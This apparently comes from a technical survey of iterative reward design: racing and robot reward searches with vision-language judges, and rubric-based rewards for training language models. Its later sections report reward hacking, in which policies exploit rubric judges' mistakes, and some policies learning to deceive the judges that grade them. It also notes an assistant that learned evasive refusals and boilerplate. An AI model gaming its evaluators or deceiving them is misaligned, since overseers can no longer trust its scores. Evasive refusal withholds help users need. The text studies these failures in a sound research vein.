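The test also requires knowing which attempts succeeded, and a designer with a hidden fitness function may not know this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a version of CARD that accepts every reward when the benchmark has no success flag. It also describes another pre-training test, which checks that a reward scores a scripted expert above a random policy. That test rejected none of about 600 rewards, so it saved no training. Recordings of an expert and a random policy differ so much that the test is too easy to pass. The Gran Turismo search has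 the opposite problem, with few verdicts on agents trained under similar rewards.

### Racing against GT Sophy

Ma and colleagues compared the full system with two variants, running ten searches with each of the three. The first variant wrote and trained one reward per round, so it needed no screening or judge, but a person still commented on every agent. This variant is close to Text2Reward, and roughly equivalent to the full system with a judge that guesses at random. The second variant kept the ten rewards and the judge but replaced the person's comments with a language model's description of the winner.

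Ma and colleagues tested the final agents over 100 four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from last place, and kept the middle half of the results. An agent that spent too long touching other cars or driving off the track was scored as last, whatever its actual position. They set each of these two limits at the highest value found among five GT Sophy agents they had trained.

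| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained during the search | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| Final agents within the limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average place than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance to the first car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

The distance was 318 metres for GT Sophy and 549 metres for a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. RL experts and game designers spent a long time refining GT Sophy's reward, so it is impressive that a system starting from one vague sentence sometimes beats it, even if seven out of ten searches do not.

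The evidence that the comparisons helped is weaker. The full system did better on every measure than the version with one reward per round, with the same number of human comments. But it succeeded in only three of ten searches, against one of ten for the other version, and that difference could easily be luck. If the four successes were distributed at random among the 20 searches, the full system would get at least three of them about 29% of the time. The full system also trained five times as many policies. No version trained five policies and picked one at random, so the judge's contribution remains uncertain.

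All the races used a Mercedes-AMG GT3 on the Lake Maggiore track, so a reward that works there may not suit a slower car or a track with longer straights. The limits favour GT Sophy, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because its agents meet them by definition. They are also a crude measure of sportsmanship. Contact time counts against an agent even if another driver caused the collision, and no steward judged whether the winners had driven fairly.

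The best rewards differed from GT Sophy's. All 200 that Ma and colleagues examined had components for progress, collisions and staying on the track, as GT Sophy's reward does, but how closely a reward correlated with GT Sophy's had little to do with how well its agent raced. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found something similar on simulated robots. Across four methods, rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not generally produce better policies. One of those methods, a version of the Gran Turismo method without human comments, didn't bring its rewards closer to the benchmark's over five rounds.

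Ma and colleagues also tried two goals that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in this game, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. The people who watched judged that one search was enough for each goal. Neither goal had an established score or an expert-designed agent to compare against, so they are more realistic examples of a hidden fitness function, but Ma and colleagues couldn't say how close to optimal the driving was.

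### The value of a person's comments

Removing the person's comments made a much larger difference than removing the comparisons. Without the comments, only three of ten agents stayed within the limits, compared with all ten in the full system, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. In the version with one reward per round, which had comments but no judge, eight agents stayed within the limits. Average results were also much worse without the comments, which Ma and colleagues think is mostly because so many agents broke the limits and were given last place. One of the three agents that stayed within the limits beat GT Sophy. This is about the same proportion as in the full system, but three agents are too few to draw much of a conclusion about speed.

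A ranking identifies the best of five agents even when all five drive badly. It doesn't show what is wrong with the winner, so GPT-4o gets no guidance on what to change. A comment such as "it cuts the chicane on every lap" points to the reward component that needs work. Only the comments changed in the Gran Turismo experiment, so it provides better evidence than REvolve does that comments matter.

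The experiment is weaker evidence that a person has to write the comments. The language model that wrote the replacement comments was instructed to stay objective and give no opinion on whether behaviour was good or bad, while a person could write that the agent was too aggressive. The experiment therefore compared human criticism with neutral description, and a model that was free to criticise might have done better.

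All the human comments came from one of the paper's authors, who knew the game and the purpose of the experiment. The original sentence doesn't mention contact time or time off the track, but someone who knows what a good GT Sophy agent looks like can gradually convey those standards through comments. Some of the hidden fitness function was therefore available to the search. Commenting took very little work, and only three comments per search could affect the result, since the fourth came after the final choice.

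## Scoring recorded behaviour against the written goal

Comparing two agents shows which is better, but not whether either does what the designer asked. A model can also assess one recording at a time against the written goal. Researchers first used these assessments as the reward itself, but they were imprecise and took a lot of compute. Two systems from 2026, RDA and ROOT, keep the reward as code and have a vision-language model assess the trained policies.

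### Models that supply the reward

CLIP is a pair of neural networks that learned from captioned images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same with a text, and a matching image and text end up with similar lists. Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, used CLIP to compute a reward from the goal text and the raw camera image, without the exact positions that reward code needs. The usual formula for such rewards is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

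$$r(s) = \frac{f(x_s)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert f(x_s)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert}$$

Here x_s is the image of state s, q is the written goal, and f and g are the two networks. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position from CLIP rewards based on a one-sentence description of each task.

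However, these rewards are often noisy. According to *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), their accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the goal and on how closely the camera images resemble the model's training data. Further training on images from the task can help, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model.

A language model can instead judge a whole episode. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's goal and a text account of what the agent did, and asked whether the agent's behaviour met the goal. A small program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. In one task, agents had to bargain in a particular style, such as "versatile" or "stubborn", and the researchers gave GPT-3 only three example negotiations, with verdicts and reasons.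 The trained agents matched a hand-coded definition of the style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the definition itself. Agents trained on the verdicts of a small classifier, which had learned from the same three examples, matched the definition 33% of the time.

Kwon and colleagues also tried a case in which the fitness function really was hidden, because only the user could judge success. Ten people chose or invented a negotiating style and labelled three examples. They rated agents trained for their style at 3.72 out of 5 on average, and agents trained for the opposite style at 1.56. This was an easy test, since the two agents had opposite goals.

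A yes-or-no verdict gives no credit for partial progress, and someone has to write a program that describes each episode in words. Asking GPT-3 about every episode was also expensive, so in two of their three tasks Kwon and colleagues collected its answers in batches and reused them. Reusing answers works in a game with a few dozen possible outcomes but not for a robot arm, which almost never passes through exactly the same states twice.

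*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of questions to the judge, a vision-language model, by training a small network to imitate it. The system saves camera images while the policy trains and regularly draws random pairs of them. The judge describes and compares the two images, then chooses the one closer to the goal. The system discards pairs without a clear difference and fits a reward network to the remaining choices with the Bradley-Terry model. It then recomputes the stored rewards and continues training the policy with SAC.

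The tests covered seven tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. CLIP rewards solved only the pole task, while RL-VLM-F did better than CLIP on all seven. On six, it at least matched a version of the same method that based its choices on the benchmark's own reward. Asking the judge to score an image from 0 to 1 worked less well than asking it to choose between two images. On a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the network trained on scores predicted 0 at every step, probably because the judge had given most of the images a 0. A comparison can still favour a slightly open drawer over a shut one when both might score 0.

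The method still needed many comparisons, and Wang and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 for each robot-arm task. For cloth folding, they used OpenAI's GPT-4V because Google's Gemini-Pro did poorly, and GPT-4V's usage limits restricted them to 500 comparisons. The judge also compared still images, and in the robot-arm tasks the simulator hid the arm to focus the judge on the object. A judge given such images can't assess whether the arm lifts a cube gently.

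### From scoring steps to scoring policies

Lee and colleagues object that rewards of this kind are too coarse, because very different failures can get similar scores. A designer can't tell from a low score whether a humanoid missed the package or threw it. Their system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), uses the model's assessments only in the outer loop, where far fewer are needed. A full search produces 60 recordings to assess on a tabletop task and 120 on a humanoid task, few enough for a large model to examine each one in detail and explain its scores.

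A search has five rounds:

1. At the start, GPT-5 receives the instruction, the simulator's code and a picture. It splits the task into about five subtasks, or about ten if the task is long.
2. It writes four reward programs for a tabletop task, or eight for a humanoid task. Each program is a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, plus a large reward for success.
3. SAC trains a policy on each program.
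4. The system records three rollouts of each policy. For every subtask in every rollout, GPT-5 describes the behaviour, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
5. The system averages the scores, and the policy with the highest average wins the round.
6. GPT-5 reads a summary of the winner's failures and may reword one subtask.
7. It then revises the winning program to correct those failures, which produces the next batch.

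For policy n, with K rollouts and J subtasks, the average is

$$\bar{s}_n = \frac{1}{KJ}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J} s_{n,k,j}$$

Every subtask has the same weight, so a policy can score well without achieving the goal. In one published rollout, a robot arm picked up a charger, carried it to the socket and hovered without plugging it in. Its subtask scores were 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.7. GPT-5's explanation, which was more useful than the average, was that the rewards for position and alignment had levelled off near the socket, so pushing further would have added little reward. A revised program adds a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

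GPT-5 judges from pictures, the reward code and the value of each reward term during the rollout, and is prompted to use those values as evidence. Game data helped the judge in Gran Turismo, but those numbers came from the game, while these come from the reward code being assessed. A badly written term can therefore mislead the judge about the behaviour that the term fails to reward.

The search also has some access to the fitness function, because the simulator's code contains the benchmark's success condition and GPT-5 has instructions to reward success. RDA therefore tests whether a judge can supply the missing part of the goal, which is how the robot should succeed.

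### Pushing a package with both hands

In the package task, the humanoid has to push a box to a target with both hands. GPT-5 split the task into seven subtasks. In the published rollout, the humanoid crouched and pushed the box by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the rollout 1 for getting behind the box, 1 for lining up with the target and 0.5 for each of the other five subtasks, for an average of 0.64. On the third subtask, placing both hands firmly on the back of the box, GPT-5 noted that the hand contact was weak and uneven.

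GPT-5 concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the third subtask to require both palms on the box throughout the push. The revised program gives each hand a contact score between 0 and 1, c_L and c_R, and multiplies the two main rewards for moving the box by the lower score:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = \big(1 - e^{-\max(v,0)}\big)\min(c_L, c_R), \qquad r_{\text{progress}} = e^{-d}\min(c_L, c_R)$$

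Here v is the speed of the box towards the target and d is its distance from it. Suppose the box moves at 0.4 metres per second while one hand scores 0.6 and the other 0. The program multiplies by the lower score, so the robot gets nothing for forward motion. Multiplying by the average would give it about 0.1. If both hands score 0.6, it gets about 0.2.

However, the contact scores depend on how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, so a hand that hovers there without touching the box also counts as contact, which someone would have to watch the robot to notice.

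The box in this rollout also stopped just short of the target. GPT-5 reported this without finding a cause, but there is a possible one in the published starting program. Success earns 8 and ends the episode, while the other reward terms together can earn up to 1.1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.98, an agent that collects 0.5 per step beside the target can expect nearly 25 in discounted reward from a long wait, so it gains by not finishing. This would be another case of reward flooding, but the rewards in the rollout's log have different names from those in the program, so the explanation is only plausible.

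Lee and colleagues report that the success rate on this task reached 100% early in the search, when the alignment score was only 0.30. By the end, alignment had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. Success rate alone would have given no reason to continue the search after the first few rounds.

### RDA against Eureka

Alignment here means how well the behaviour matches the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues say they divided the average by 5, but that could never give a result below 0.2, so they must have rescaled the ratings some other way. They also ran Eureka with GPT-5, using the same instructions and training budget.

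ManiSkill is the set of 12 tabletop tasks, and HumanoidBench contributed four longer tasks for a humanoid:

| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka differ little, although only RDA learned to plug in the charger. Most of these tasks have few wrong ways to succeed. On HumanoidBench, RDA's policies succeeded slightly less often than Eureka's but followed the instructions much better. We would expect this if the judge was adding information about how to succeed, but the results are averaged over only four tasks. In one, a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it.

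To find out which part of RDA mattered, Lee and colleagues added its components to Eureka one at a time. They averaged the results over the charger and package tasks:

| System | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| + continuing from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| + visual analysis of rollouts | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| + subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Visual analysis accounts for 0.47 of the total gain of 0.53 in alignment. But RDA did especially well on these two tasks, so the gain is probably smaller on others. Reducing the number of rewards per round from eight to one lowered the full system's alignment from 0.84 to 0.46 and its success rate from 1.00 to 0.20.

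A search took roughly 20 to 40 GPU-hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

### Grading with a model like the judge

GPT-5 guided RDA's search and GPT-4.1 graded the results. Lee and colleagues used a different model for grading to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may make some of the same mistakes. If both rate a shuffling walk as natural, the search can produce more shuffling and the grade can rise as a result.

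A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each rating is the sum of the true fitness F, an error c that both models share, and an error that belongs to one model alone:

$$S_{\text{search}} = F + c + e_1, \qquad S_{\text{grade}} = F + c + e_2$$

Suppose also that all four quantities are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. A policy that the search rates 3 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in each of F, c and e₁. The grader's score doesn't include e₁, so it is expected to be 2 points above average, and only 1 of those points is a real improvement in F. Averaging four answers from the grader reduces random variation in e₂ but doesn't change c.

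Nobody has measured c for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on these videos, and Lee and colleagues did not compare the alignment ratings with human ratings. The success rates come from the simulator and avoid this problem, so the result on the charger task is solid. RDA's advantage on HumanoidBench depends almost entirely on GPT-4.1's ratings. The example in which Eureka's humanoid throws the package while RDA's pushes it supports those ratings, but it is only one example.

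### Returning to earlier rewards

RDA revises the winner of the latest round, so one bad round can lead the search away from a good idea. ROOT, which Sadikoglu and colleagues built for robot movement styles, keeps every experiment in a tree that links each reward to the one it revised, and can continue from any of them. Each entry holds the reward program, the trained policy, the planned change, the training measurements, a critique of the video and a short note on the lessons learned. Keeping failed experiments helps the search avoid repeating them.

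The search starts with several independent rewards. After that, each experiment has three stages:

1. **Reason.** One language model looks through the tree and proposes which reward to revise and how. A second model criticises the proposal and has to name at least one past experiment that the first overlooked. A third settles the argument and writes a detailed plan.
2. **Execute.** Another call to the language model writes the new reward program, and PPO trains a fresh policy on it.
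3. **Observe.** Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the policy from several angles and describes how it differs from the requested behaviour. The system adds the result to the tree.

The instructions tell the first model to choose a different starting point if at least two revisions of the same reward bring no improvement. Suppose the first reward teaches a robot to move its legs in the right rhythm without going anywhere, and two attempts to add forward motion ruin the rhythm. ROOT can return to the first reward and try a different change. The instructions also tell the model to trust measurements over the video critique when they conflict, for example when the critique describes steady walking but the robot fell after a few steps.

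When the budget runs out, ROOT compares the written descriptions of all the policies and returns the policy whose description seems closest to the request. It has no equivalent of RDA's average score.

Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with five other methods, including Eureka, Text2Reward and CARD, on seven movement tasks. Three vision-language models not used in the search rated posture and coordination from 1 to 5. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the next best method averaged 3.56. But ROOT ranked first alone on only two tasks, tied for first on four, and came just behind Eureka on the seventh. Its average is higher mainly because each of the other methods did badly on at least one task.

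People also compared videos for three of the tasks without knowing which method had produced them. Leaving out ties, they preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task. These figures combine comparisons against all the other methods, including some that had barely learned the task, so the human evidence supports ROOT much less strongly than the models' ratings do. The panel of models was also not fully independent of the search, since Google makes both Gemini and Gemma 4, one of the panel's three models.

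Despite its extra reasoning, ROOT used less training compute than Eureka on the two tasks for which Sadikoglu and colleagues compared resource use, though considerably more than CARD. It made more calls to language and vision models than the other methods that write reward code, but fewer than LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences.

On three tasks, removing the record of past experiments from ROOT lowered the average rating from 3.98 to 2.80, and removing the video critique as well lowered it to 1.84. No version kept the record and removed only the critique, so it is unclear from this experiment which of the two matters more. The reported variation comes from testing one selected policy several times, not from repeating the search, so some of these differences could be due to luck in a single search.

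### When the ratings and the measurements disagree

The largest lead for ROOT was on a task called crab-crawl, in which a four-legged robot has to crawl sideways with coordinated leg movements and a low, stable body. Sadikoglu and colleagues also wrote a program that measures the gait from the timing of the robot's footsteps. The two measures rank the methods differently:

| Method | Models' rating | Gait accuracy |
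|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.44 | 47.7% |
| Language to Rewards | 3.67 | 32.3% |
| LAPP | 3.39 | 31.2% |
| Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Eureka | 2.56 | 1.8% |
| CARD | 2.56 | 1.4% |

Text2Reward has the best gait accuracy but only the fourth-best rating. The models' rating may be right. The gait program checks for legs on the same side moving together, which isn't in the written goal, and it doesn't check whether the body stays low. People preferred ROOT to the other methods overall on this task, but the results are pooled, so they don't show how ROOT compared with Text2Reward alone.

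The models' ratings are harder to defend for a trot. The written goal requires diagonally opposite legs to move together, but the models gave LAPP's policy 3.94 out of 5 even though its gait accuracy was 0%. The trot formula multiplies four scores, so moving at the wrong speed could have produced the zero even if the legs moved correctly. Sadikoglu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from such cases that the models' ratings can't establish correct coordination by themselves.

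Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred ROOT's trotting policy to a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, without further training, and checked its gait with foot sensors instead of a judge. The sensors recorded diagonal pairs of legs landing together. Over seven or eight trials per controller, ROOT's policy stepped more regularly than the manufacturer's controller, but the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs more closely synchronized.

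## Written criteria as rewards for language models

In the robot systems, a judge assesses a few dozen recordings and the policy trains on reward code. Developers who train language models to answer open-ended questions often can't write such code, because no program can check whether a piece of medical advice is good. Instead, a language model marks the answers, and those marks are the reward. As in the robot systems, the goal is a text, such as a set of principles, a rubric or a checklist, and the fitness function is hidden. What matters is whether the advice helped the person who asked, and nobody measures that during training.

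### How an answer becomes a number

The policy here is the language model in training. Its state is the prompt plus the text written so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete answer. Training on a rubric usually works like this:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight.
2. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
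3. A judge, which is another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A formula turns these verdicts into one number per answer.
5. The policy-optimisation method makes the answers with above-average numbers more likely.

For the fourth step, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. The fifth step uses GRPO, a variant of PPO that doesn't need a second network to predict returns. Like DERL, GRPO measures how many standard deviations each reward is above or below the group's average.

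Suppose someone writes, "I have a cold and a bad headache. What can I take?" The rubric has four criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) items:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable painkiller | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| States the maximum daily dose | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
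| Suggests rest and fluids | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.67** | **1.00** |

The short answer recommends paracetamol, gives the maximum dose and warns that many cold remedies already contain it. The long answer meets all four criteria, but it also recommends a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, so a person who followed it could take too much. In a group of one long answer and three short ones, the long answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each short one gets −0.58. Training therefore makes the dangerous answer more likely, even though the judge marked every criterion correctly.

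Adding a criterion against doubling up on a drug may not fix this. If it has the weight of 0.9 that Gunjal and colleagues give to pitfalls, the short answer scores 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 and the long one still scores higher, at 3.0/3.9 = 0.77, because the advice about doctors and rest adds more to its score than the overdose takes away.

An alternative is to give a reward of 1 only when an answer meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this with the fractional reward on a model learning to follow complicated instructions. The all-or-nothing reward led to an average score of 58.1, against 53.6 for the fractional one, although it did worse in one of the three categories. Like other sparse rewards, it can also fail to distinguish a better answer from a worse one. Both headache answers would score 0, so the policy would learn nothing from comparing them.

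### From human comparisons to written principles

Before rubrics, the standard method was to learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a *preference model* learns to score the chosen answers higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to raise this score. The method typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that nobody can read that many labels and understand what goal they add up to.

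Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced the human labels about harm with 16 written principles. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. In the first stage of training, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, then learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second, a language model compares pairs of answers, using one randomly chosen principle each time. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harm, together with 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness made by humans.

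Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful than assistants trained on human labels alone. Part of that advantage may come from a change in the workers' instructions. When Anthropic collected the older labels, it asked people to choose the more harmless answer. Refusing to engage is harmless, so the preference model probably learned to reward evasion. In the new tests, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the older assistants were judged by a different standard from the one they were trained on.

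After too much training, the new assistant became overly harsh or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, but they judged the improvement only by reading samples.

### Criteria for each prompt

A general principle can't mention the maximum dose of paracetamol. Gunjal and colleagues therefore had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. In one experiment, they trained a model with seven billion parameters on about 3,500 health prompts. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that come with rubrics written by physicians:

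| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the three rubric versions, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating, which did better than the weighted average in the main experiments. Rubrics added 4.2 points with a reference answer and 8.1 points without one. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method is significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but the difference in the table is only 0.3 points.

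In the main experiments, with about 20,000 prompts each for medicine and science, rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to overall ratings. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so the policy may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. On a multiple-choice science test, where answers are either right or wrong, the gain was up to 7%.

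*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. A language model produces answers of varying quality, and another lists the ways they could fail. This produces more specific checks than writing a checklist from the instruction alone. A language model judge then scores an answer 25 times on each item, and the system averages the scores. For items that language models check badly, such as "contains the letter R at least three times", a short program also checks the answer.

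They compared their checklist method with two leading preference models, the same judge without a checklist, and two other baselines. Only the checklist method improved the starting model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, it raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered the starting score to 76.1, which suggests that the written criteria caused the gain. But one of the preference models did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, and the other reached 83.5 on InFoBench.

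More recent work tries to bring automatic criteria closer to what people want. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that learns to write rubrics from people's choices between research reports. Rubrics written for a specific question predicted new choices better than general rubrics did. *Rubricon* (2026) revises each rubric in two rounds. Its rubrics agreed with human rubrics more closely than those of any other method in the comparison, but their average agreement was only 0.428, where 1 would be perfect.

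### A judge inside the inner loop

The judge has far more to assess in rubric training than in RDA. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, so the judge assesses 320,000 answers in one pass through 20,000 prompts. The judge's mistakes also go directly into the reward, whereas in RDA a mistake can change which reward program wins a round. If the judge treats any answer with headings as well organised, headings become more common in the next batch, and the judge rewards them again.

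Developers are also pushed towards cheap judges because there are so many answers to score. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with GPT-4o-mini and used a stronger judge, which cost at least 20 times as much per word, only for periodic checks. Viswanathan and colleagues avoid this problem by having their judge score a fixed set of answers before training starts. The judge's mistakes in that set can still mislead the policy, but the policy can't discover new ones by trial and error.

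In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained a policy with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training then checked the judges' verdicts. On answers from the starting policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

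Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy's answers had newly received credit for. They calculated the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase under the weak judge may overstate the growth in exploitation. Once a policy meets all the criteria it can, most of its new credits will be mistakes, even if there are no more mistakes than before. But the medical policy's answers also got worse on HealthBench, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score under the strong judge was still rising at the end.

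The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some parts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. For the headache question, it might accept "follow the instructions on the packet" as a statement of the maximum dose.

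In these experiments the true quality of an answer is unknown, and the panel could be wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately introducing a bias. They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as certain words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. This bonus was large, since an ordinary score just above 0.5 already counted as success.

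In six of eight training runs, the policy learned to exploit the feature, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers at the beginning of training, because rewarding those answers also made the feature more common. Normal training raised the starting model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the other two biases tested on health questions, the model still improved slightly.

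### Correct marks for worse answers

The overdose in the headache example needs no mistake by the judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in their medical policy trained with the strong judge. They asked the three panel models to compare its answers with those of the starting policy. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. These are the average changes in the ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

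| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The decline likely happened because the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what an answer should contain, and only about 9% on being correct or leaving things out. It is easier to list five facts that belong in an answer than all the false or irrelevant things that don't. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

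HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on things an answer should contain. This policy's HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training, but the panel, judging without a rubric, thought the policy's answers had become worse. Gains on HealthBench, including those that Gunjal and colleagues report, are therefore weaker evidence of better advice than they seem.

Human experts gave a more favourable verdict on a different task, writing research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model on rubrics for this task, and machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the starting model's in 70% of their assessments. Their preferences are closer to the real fitness function than any model's rating, although the experts didn't carry out the plans. A jury of leading models agreed with the experts only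 weakly, with a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so model panels, including Mahmoud and colleagues', may not reliably predict which answers people would prefer. No patients or doctors compared the medical answers, so it is uncertain how much worse they were.

### Stronger judges and changing criteria

A better judge helps mostly by delaying the point at which policies exploit it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of four sizes to imitate a much larger model, which also graded the final policies. When the judges gave a score immediately, every policy eventually scored high with its own judge while its scores from the larger model fell. With bigger judges, the scores from the larger model peaked higher and fell later. Giving the largest of these judges a rubric for each prompt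 improved its agreement with the larger model, but the policies still exploited it.

The larger model also gave high ratings to policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, but inspection showed that some of these policies had learned to deceive both the larger model and the judges. This is an extreme case of the shared mistakes that could also affect RDA's grades. A reasoning judge can need as much computing power as the policy itself.

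Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to decide when to stop training without a second judge. They generate answers from the policy with the rubric provided, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. A shrinking drop means the policy has absorbed the rubric. In all four runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop. The method doesn't detect omissions in the rubric, because the panel's score uses the same criteria.

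Designers can also add criteria when they notice a problem. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that some models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, without unnecessary information. Another team, He and colleagues, added similar criteria and reports that without them its model produced overlong answers and text that misled the judge. Neither team measured how much exploitation remained, and such criteria only cover exploits that someone has already noticed.

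Yang and colleagues leave the rubric as it is but ignore a random part of it at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Without this change, their medical policy's score from the training judge rose to 72%, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points. The improvement is useful but predictably limited, because each criterion keeps the same average influence over many steps, and the policy still gains from any criterion the judge consistently misreads.

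Changing the criteria during training is easier with GRPO than with PPO, because GRPO compares only answers from the same group. The criteria can change between steps as long as every answer in a group is scored on the same ones. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to add criteria while the policy trains. Its method compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria, which improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

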